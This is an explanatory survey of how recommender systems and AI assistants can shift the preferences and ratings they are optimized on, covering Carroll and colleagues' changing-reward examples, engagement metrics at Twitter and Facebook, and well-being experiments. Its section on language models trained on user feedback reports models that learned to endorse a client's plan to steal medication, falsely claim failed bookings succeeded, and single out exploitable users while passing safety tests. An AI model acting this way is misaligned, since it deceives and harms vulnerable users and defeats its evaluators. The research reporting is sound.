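These experiments used standards that were easy to check, such as whether code passes its tests or what a larger model prefers. For welfare, each check means following someone up, perhaps for months. A company can save effort by checking the system's picks instead of a random sample of options. It could give small groups of users the best of 10 options, then 100, then 1,000, and measure their sleep, regret and life satisfaction at each step. If 300 people receive the system's picks and none suffers a serious harm, the company can be 95% confident that the rate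 of such harm is below 1%. To see whether average welfare is still rising, it would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

If welfare has only one peak, the company can stop at the first step that brings no improvement. A recommender that searches millions of videos still needs a trial at that scale.

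## Systems that change the preferences and reports they are scored on

A recommender system influences the people whose behaviour it measures. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop: people's behaviour becomes training data, the data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects how they behave next.

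Some ways of raising a system's scores only distort the measurement. If an assistant hides a mistake from a user, or asks for a rating when he is in a good mood, asking him again once he knows about the mistake, or at another time, would expose the problem. A change in preferences is harder to deal with, because the later rating can be sincere and accurate. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries scores better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although the outcome might have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

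Some evidence suggests that AI systems can change what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who talked to an AI tuned to seek a relationship with them ended up about 6 percentage points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people whose AI was tuned to avoid a relationship. The experiment measured intentions, which are weaker evidence than later behaviour. A product that creates demand for itself will look increasingly valuable on any measure based on demand.

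### Whose judgement counts

Designers usually give a system one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R_θ(s, a, s′), where a is the system's action, s and s′ are the states of the world before and after it, and θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The action can affect both s′ and the next θ, so it helps determine how the person will judge later actions. Before a system can maximize total reward, the designer has to decide which θ to use to score each step.

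In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or leaves him alone each evening. Bob initially values an evening without them at 10 and an evening with them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next evening, and he then values an evening with them at 100 and one without them at −100. He returns to his old views after an evening without them. The table covers three evenings under each of the eight answers that Carroll and colleagues compare.

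| Whose judgement counts | Never show them | Always show them | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each evening | 30 | 100 | Converts him |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Converts him |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob each evening, but the system may not alter how his views develop | 30 | Forbidden | Leaves him alone |
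| Bob this evening, ignoring later ones | 10 | −100 | Leaves him alone |
| One version of Bob, chosen by the designer | 30 (original) or −300 (convert) | −300 (original) or 300 (convert) | Depends on the choice |
| Every version of Bob, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | 30 (original), −300 (convert) | −300 (original), 300 (convert) | Leaves him alone |

If Bob judges each evening as it comes, converting him lowers the score by 110 on the first evening and raises it by 90 on each later one, so the net effect is positive from the third evening onwards. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders trained to maximize total engagement come closest to this rule. They compare standard RLHF to letting the final Bob judge, because labellers rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have won them over.

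Six of the eight answers can protect Bob, but they fail in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, serving his initial preferences means keeping him one, even if he later drifts away and wants to stay away. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even while he is miserable. Serving what he would have wanted without the system has the same result, because he would have kept the ambition. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that an assistant tied closely to someone's past preferences will fit them less and less well as society changes.

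A system that ignores the future has no reason to convert Bob, but it has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later. A system that looked further ahead would avoid the clickbait but convert Bob. Designers therefore can't remove every bad incentive by changing how far ahead a system plans. The two strictest answers, which forbid any influence or require every version of the person to be at least as well off, often leave the system with no permitted action, which would rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist.

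The most troubling example has the same rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she values at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she values at −100. Once a nudge has got her moving, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the rewards can do both. A fuller description of the two cases might give different rewards, but the designer would then need a way to measure whatever makes conspiracy theories different from exercise.

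### Penalizing preference shifts in a simulated recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a partial remedy on simulated users. Each user's preferences gave every item a value, and the user usually chose higher-valued items. Over time, users' preferences drifted towards ones that the recommender's content satisfied more easily. The researchers deliberately made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those preferences.

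The items that users chose were scored against three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time, the preferences the user started with, and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. A penalized recommender was trained on all three scores together, and the other recommenders were trained only on the first.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
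|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty moved users' preferences far from where they started and towards a single point. It had the highest engagement, but users would have disliked the choices it led them to make if their preferences had developed without its influence. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. A company couldn't observe real users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from past choices. The penalty still worked, raising the combined score from 3.4 to 15.5.

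The penalized recommender did well on the scores it was trained to raise, so the experiment doesn't show whether those were the right scores to raise. A person who comes to love classical music after a recommender introduces them to it has also moved away from both baselines. The researchers accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless changes, but recommend it as a cautious default.

### Language models trained on users' feedback

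A chat assistant can adapt its influence to the person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. They had other language models play its users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained it towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or violence. In another, users asked for a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

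Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

Most real therapy clients would not reward such advice, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated clients gullible enough to do so. The model learned to give harmful advice to those clients and to treat the others properly. When half the clients were exploitable and otherwise differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, it learned to identify them by colour. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the groups, it relied on the conversation and made more mistakes. In that case, 75% of its conversations with exploitable clients were harmful, as were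 20% of those with the others.

Adding standard safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm to therapy clients, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of clients.

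No real people took part, and the researchers created the exploitable users and made the booking tool fail every time. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often this would happen in a real product. They do show that a system can behave well on average and still seriously harm a small share of its users, which at 2% of a billion users would be 20 million people.

Later work has found related patterns. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 6.3% rise in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, despite instructions to be truthful. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained an assistant partly to attract heart reactions from real users. It received 28% more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness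 and safety scores fell. Too much of this training produced replies that kept ending "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. Such replies can collect hearts without changing what users want.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for deeper effects in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, such as users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of such effects. This is a correlation, and some people may like to defer, but it suggests that training on approval alone would not discourage such conversations.

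### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Preferences also adapt when nobody is trying to change them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but he isn't as well off as a fox who got some. Elster contrasts this unconscious adjustment with deliberately training oneself to want less, which can be reasonable.

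Amartya Sen argues that lasting deprivation has a similar effect, so that people's desires and reports understate how badly off they are. He cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only about one in forty widows, who were generally more deprived. Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water but did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme taught them otherwise, they became much more discontented and began to demand clean water and a health visitor.

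A system trained to maximize these women's satisfaction could have scored higher by keeping them away from the programme, at least until the water arrived. Lowering people's expectations would also score as well as improving their lives, if both raised their ratings equally. But adaptation isn't always a loss. Someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming, and it would be odd to dismiss that as sour grapes. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences for this reason, and would use the person's own appraisal of them to separate the good from the bad.

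### What someone would want on reflection

Bruckner's answer resembles the version of desire theory that counts what people would want if they were fully informed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a man who values smoking only because he wrongly believes it hardly affects his health. An assistant could tell him the facts and see whether he still wants to smoke.

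Few cases are so simple. The philosopher Roderick Firth imagined an ideal observer who knows everything, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed serving what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can be put in such a state and asked. Any actual procedure is a substitute, such as having people read a leaflet, think for a week, or debate others who disagree with them.

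These substitutes can give different answers. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two contain the same information. Any procedure for informing people has to present the facts in some wording and order. If a leaflet and a debate lead someone to different conclusions, choosing between them requires a view about what good reflection is. A strict follower of Bridgman would say that each procedure defines its own kind of reflective preference, which gives a designer no reason to prefer either.

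A designer could instead try to calculate reflective preferences by modelling people's mistakes and removing their effects, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify which choices are mistakes. Letting the system run the reflection is also risky, because the system can influence how people judge the changes in their own views. For example, Bob might well say he is better informed after a month of watching conspiracy videos.

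### When influence is legitimate

Teachers, doctors and friends also change what people want, and few people think they should all stop. Kanwal and Tran say such influence is neither bad nor avoidable. They think following the rule that every version of a person must be at least as well off would often mean doing nothing, so they look for limits on influence instead.

Requiring consent beforehand is too strict as a general limit, since a pupil bored by Shakespeare may not agree to be taught to enjoy him. Approval afterwards is not enough either, because Bob approves once he has been converted. Kanwal and Tran require that people not regret the outcome too much, judged by their final preferences, but they combine this with other conditions. One, described in *Constructive Alignment*, is a budget for influence. The designer estimates how far someone's preferences have moved from what they would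 have been under some baseline, then limits both the change at each step and the total over time. This could stop a feed from transforming Bob in a week, but it would not distinguish a good teacher from a propagandist who changed people by the same amount.

How the change comes about seems a better guide. The trainer doesn't have to tell Diana anything false, and she can find out for herself whether exercise makes her feel better. Bob's new preferences depend on false beliefs, which may also stop him from trusting anyone who could correct them. Sharma and colleagues use a similar standard, counting an interaction as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less true to their values. Beliefs are the easiest of these to check. Authenticity is much harder, though regret can be a clue. Some users later said "it wasn't me"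 about messages they had sent that Claude had drafted.

The influencer's motives matter too. A shopper who knows that a salesman earns commission can discount his advice. *AI and My Values* (2026) argues that people are used to detecting such motives in one another but can't detect a system's objectives from text on a screen. A company could exploit this through what *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls preference laundering, gradually shifting users' preferences towards whatever suits it and then serving the preferences it has created. Telling users what a system is trained to increase would let them discount its advice as they do the salesman's. Some people would go further than disclosure, and 18% of respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) opposed AI that tries to influence users at all. Even a recommender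 that doesn't push a view has some influence, because it has to put something at the top of the feed.

Researchers have begun to measure the process of influence separately from its results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The researchers recorded both how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. These measures can distinguish a model that persuades with good arguments from one that persuades by frightening people. But a count of manipulative techniques is another proxy, and training a model to lower it may make the model's manipulation harder to recognize, as happened with the booking assistant.

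## Engagement and satisfaction measures in recommender systems

Companies have run recommender systems for much longer than chat assistants, and they have tried several measures of what users want. Much of the evidence about these measures comes from internal tests that outsiders know only through leaks, court cases and company blogs. Researchers have begun to study feeds without the companies' help by asking volunteers to install browser extensions that record or rearrange the posts they see.

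### How a feed gets its order

In 2023 Twitter (now X) became the first major social media platform to publish the formula that orders its feed, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The formula multiplies the predicted probability P of each action by a weight w and adds up the results:

w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

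X still describes its score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, but the predictions now come from a model based on Grok, an AI language model.

In the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov (2026) says that X published its working weights on 13 August 2026 and that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, so copying a link would have a weight of 20. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. If the chances for post B are 4%, 3% and 0.1%, its total is 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.19. B ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

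Replies are rare, so their predicted probabilities are small and would hardly affect the ranking without a large weight. The weights therefore don't imply that one reply is worth ten likes. Twitter can also change them whenever it wants. In the first version of the file that it published, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts or 54 likes, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter changed the file soon afterwards.

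*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and distinguishes four levels at which companies optimize. The first level is the company's overall goals, such as the number of people who use the service each day. The second is the goals that teams pursue over six to twelve months. The third is the decision whether to launch a change, which staff base on its effect on clicks and other measures in an experiment lasting a week or two. The fourth is the ranking formula. Staff would often like to choose the formula's weights to keep the most users in the long run, but finding those weights is a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution.

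### A user in two minds

A feed that maximizes engagement relies on the assumption, from revealed preference theory, that people do what they prefer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a feed to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a company wants only to make users better off but can observe only users' behavior.

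Two decision-makers share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive, while system 2 looks ahead, and the model treats system 2's utility as the user's welfare. Four quantities describe a session:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead, so each item costs W.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
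- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this moreishness.

When an item doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly anticipates what system 1 will do.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. It then wants to leave, but has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p) extra items. Each of these costs W and gives nothing back. Therefore

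expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. In the table, v̄ is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| p | Useful items | Impulsive items | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
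| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0 (19 if the user came) | 0 (−4 if the user came) |

A company that kept making its feed more moreish would see sessions lengthen until the user suddenly quit. Engagement peaks at 15 items, where the user's net benefit from the visit is zero. The user quits at that point only because system 2 has accurate foresight in the model. Someone who underestimated p could keep coming back when p is 0.9, look at 19 items each time and end every visit 4 worse off.

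In other cases engagement and welfare rise together. If p is 0 and the company finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95, the session grows to 20 items and utility doubles to 10. Content that appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. If average value is 1.5 + 0.4p, for example, utility rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, so engagement is a good guide to utility up to that point. Utility then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where engagement is highest.

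Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds system 2's interest for longer while offering less value per item. The second can happen without any impulsiveness. For example, a series of tutorials that averages 20 items worth 1.2 each gives a net utility of 4, while a better series that averages 10 items worth 1.5 each gives 5.

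They also prove a guarantee. Suppose that no available content has a p above α, that average values all lie within β of some v₀, and that the session that is best for the user averages T items. Maximizing engagement then costs the user at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.1, β = 0.01, v₀ = 1.5 and T = 10, the loss in utility is at most 0.37, out of about 5. With α = 0.5, the loss could be as much as 1.7. A language course might meet the stricter condition, but a feed of short videos probably wouldn't.

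The company can't observe p, so Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest ways of detecting it. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, the content was probably moreish. The company can also survey users and check whether changes that lengthen sessions leave people more or less satisfied. Comparing long sessions with short ones instead would be misleading, because long sessions mostly belong to people whose interest lasted. In the model's example with p at 0.8, people whose sessions last 10 items end up 0.3 worse off on average, while those who stay for 20 items gain 1.1 and those who stay for 40 gain 8.5. Yet users as a group would gain more from the less moreish feed, which has shorter sessions.

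Counting only system 2's utility, as the model does, is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. A hedonist would also count any pleasure people get from the extra items.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one they said what emotions the author was expressing, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets they also answered questions about partisanship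 and how they now felt towards each side.

The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations. A dash marks a question that applied only to political tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | – | +0.24 |
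| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also made readers slightly happier, sadder and more anxious. The last row is the most relevant to whether engagement measures preference. People wanted the tweets that Twitter chose slightly more than recent ones, although the reverse was true for political tweets, so engagement contains some information about what people want. Use differed much more than this small overall gain might suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter test in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

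Milli and her co-authors then simulated a feed using the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two rankings.

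A feed built on stated preferences could therefore suit each reader and still be bad for the people its posts attack. Many tweets had equal ratings, so the researchers could partly remedy this by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit covers a single point in time, so it leaves out any effect of the ranking on what people write or whom they follow.

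Some kinds of engagement, such as following an account, fit people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds' posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values. Among those posts, the values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The correlation for promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

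Posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply in order to disagree. X gives replies much more weight than likes, so it may learn to show people posts they object to. The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on personal engagement contain only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. More generally, Lerman argues that a system that learns from behaviour will mostly learn about quick emotional reactions, because they are easier to predict than considered ones, being more frequent and more alike from person to person.

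A company that gives more weight to people's considered preferences may get less engagement. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found that recommendations based on what people ideally wanted got somewhat less engagement than those based on what they actually wanted.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook felt a responsibility to make its services "good for people's wellbeing", and the company introduced a measure called meaningful social interactions (MSI). *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* describes MSI as a well-being metric. In practice it was another weighted sum of predicted actions, with heavy weights on comments and other exchanges between people.

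Facebook tested the change by keeping some users on the old ranking for six months and surveying 100,000 people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the survey found no difference in general well-being between users on the old and new rankings. If the groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average benefit was probably tiny. Another test, in 2018, found that the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook by 0.5%. A 2019 document describes the effects on satisfaction with the news feed as barely significant or not significant.

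Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric fails because arguments produce at least as many comments as friendly conversations. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal analysis in 2020 compared posts' reach with survey responses about whether the posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, were more likely than average to be rated bad for the world and less likely to be rated good, as Goodhart's law would predict. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares, thereby conceding that, at least for politics, these were poor signs of meaningful interaction.

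### Asking people about each item

Platforms can also ask users directly whether a post was worth their time or how many stars a video deserves. YouTube's "valued watchtime" relies on such ratings, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using surveys about individual items. Because the company chooses at random whom to survey, very active users can't dominate the results as they can with likes and comments, and organized groups have a harder time manipulating them.

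The predictions that fill in for missing answers can be weak. One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. On the assumptions used earlier for bell curves, the video with the highest predicted rating out of 1,000 would then be only about 0.65 standard deviations above average in its actual rating (0.2 × 3.2). If actual ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with how worthwhile a video was, and the predictions contain no other information about that, the video would be about 0.3 standard deviations above average in how worthwhile it was. Part of the problem may be random error in people's answers. But platforms also reported that the same model can work well for one type of content and badly for another, so a model that is accurate on average may still predict poorly for, say, political videos.

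Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. On five-point scales, most people answer 4 or 5 because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube has tried a scale of "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gives people more options for distinguishing between videos they like.

Several platforms have experimented with the wording of survey questions until the answers correlated with measures of quality they already had. Former Facebook employees say that the company picked "good for the world" partly because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can use this approach to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. Also, if staff choose a question because its answers match their own misinformation score, the match can't confirm that users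 agree with the score.

Using surveys about individual items in ranking changes what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Some platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with people continuing to use the service, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. There is even less evidence about whether using these surveys improves viewers' lives.

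A rating of a single video also leaves out W, the value of what the viewer could have been doing instead. Someone might give five stars to a video at one in the morning and still have been better off asleep. Adding up the night's ratings would make the problem worse, because every extra video raises the total. A question about the whole session could capture some of what the viewer gave up, and one platform recommended such questions as a compromise between rating single items and measuring general attitudes.

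### Return visits as long-term value

Many companies treat retention, or whether people keep using a service, as the best sign of its long-term value to users. The argument is that people find it easier to decide not to open an app tomorrow than to stop scrolling once they're in it. Kleinberg's model supports this up to a point, since it assumes that system 2 decides whether to visit.

Suppose that W varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across users, because some have better alternatives than others, and that v̄ is still 1.5 and q is still 0.9.

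| p | Items per visit | Share of users who visit | Items per user, counting those who stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 86% | 9.5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 57% | 8.0 |

A company that looked only at the length of visits would wrongly think its feed was improving, because it would not be counting the people who stayed away.

Tracking retention over months or years has exposed harms that shorter tests missed. Facebook gave one group of users a ranking with fewer quality controls, such as the penalty for clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more views, but two years later they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising.

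But retention shows only whether a visit is worth more to someone than the alternative, not how much more. In the first table, where every user has the same W, everyone keeps visiting as p rises from 0 to 5/6, while the benefit falls from 5 to 0. People may also return because their friends use the service. Each of them could then prefer that everyone left but still have a good reason not to leave alone.

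A service can also raise retention by making life without it worse. Suppose p is 0.8 and W falls from 1 to 0.8 because the user has become restless on evenings without the app. The net utility of a visit rises from 1 to 3.8, so the user has more reason to return, even though the visit itself is no better than before. Kleinberg and his co-authors leave this kind of addiction out of their model, but they mention experiments in which people who stopped using social media didn't seem less happy, and some seemed happier. If retention were a reliable measure of welfare, most of those people should have been worse off after stopping.

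### Well-being as the target

Some researchers want AI developers to measure well-being itself. Stray (2020) proposed that companies work with the communities their systems affect to choose indicators of well-being. That year, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. It covers areas such as health, work and community, and recommends repeating the assessment as the system develops. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* proposes that members of a community agree on shared principles and use them to define a measure of social media's overall effect on individuals and society.

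These indices measure welfare more closely than clicks do, and they can include people who don't use the service but are affected by it. They are much less useful for ranking posts. A community's health or life satisfaction changes slowly and for many reasons, so a system can't use a quarterly index to work out which of the billions of posts it showed did any good. Cunningham and colleagues found little public evidence about using surveys of users' overall well-being to guide what a platform shows.

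Experiments can isolate a platform's effect, but the effect is usually small. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 39,000 for a difference of 0.02. Large platforms can run experiments of this size for a major redesign, but not for each of the many small changes they test.

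The largest independent test so far is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension rearranged the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers. The researchers assigned 9,386 people at random to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives:

- The first moved up posts and comments that a model rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
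- The second did the same and moved down insults and outrage.
- The third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- The fifth added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

The researchers measured well-being with the WHO-5, a questionnaire that asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm or active, woken up rested, and found their daily life interesting. Across the five alternatives combined, they found no effect on well-being. An index of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. An index of people's experiences on the platforms, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that upset them, worsened by 0.038 standard deviations.

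The news feed reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the two largest reductions, but made people's reported experiences worse by 0.068. A company would therefore have rejected this feed if it was choosing for users' experience, but kept it if it was choosing for social harmony. The feed that promoted thoughtful posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility by almost as much (0.042) without significantly worsening people's experiences.

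Engagement changed very little. Across the alternative rankings combined, users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's own ranking therefore wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there, so a company's claim that a healthier feed would reduce engagement needs testing.

The result for well-being is good evidence against a large effect, but only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Without adjusting for how people felt at the start, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. Adjusting for this makes the test more sensitive, though how much depends on how stable people's answers are. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so participants probably also saw many unaltered feeds.

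Two other recent experiments offer less evidence about welfare, because the results that Stray and his co-authors cite from them are about politics and don't show whether users' lives improved. In the first, from 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved polarizing posts down people's X feeds for ten days, which reduced hostility between parties by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, from 2026, Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the ranked and chronological feeds. They found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no effect on hostility.

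Narrower measures respond more readily to changes in a platform than general well-being does. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change. Meta's surveys also ask whether people have experienced bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week, and changes to ranking often affect the answers. A company could reasonably use such reports to reduce particular harms, but they would be a poor sole target because an empty feed would get a perfect score.

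An average can also hide serious effects on a few people. An average change of 1% may be a change of 10% for a tenth of users and none for the rest. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and that harm would barely affect the results of a well-being survey of the whole population. YouTube has tried to address this by measuring how much unhealthy content the most exposed 5% of viewers watch, instead of the average across all viewers.

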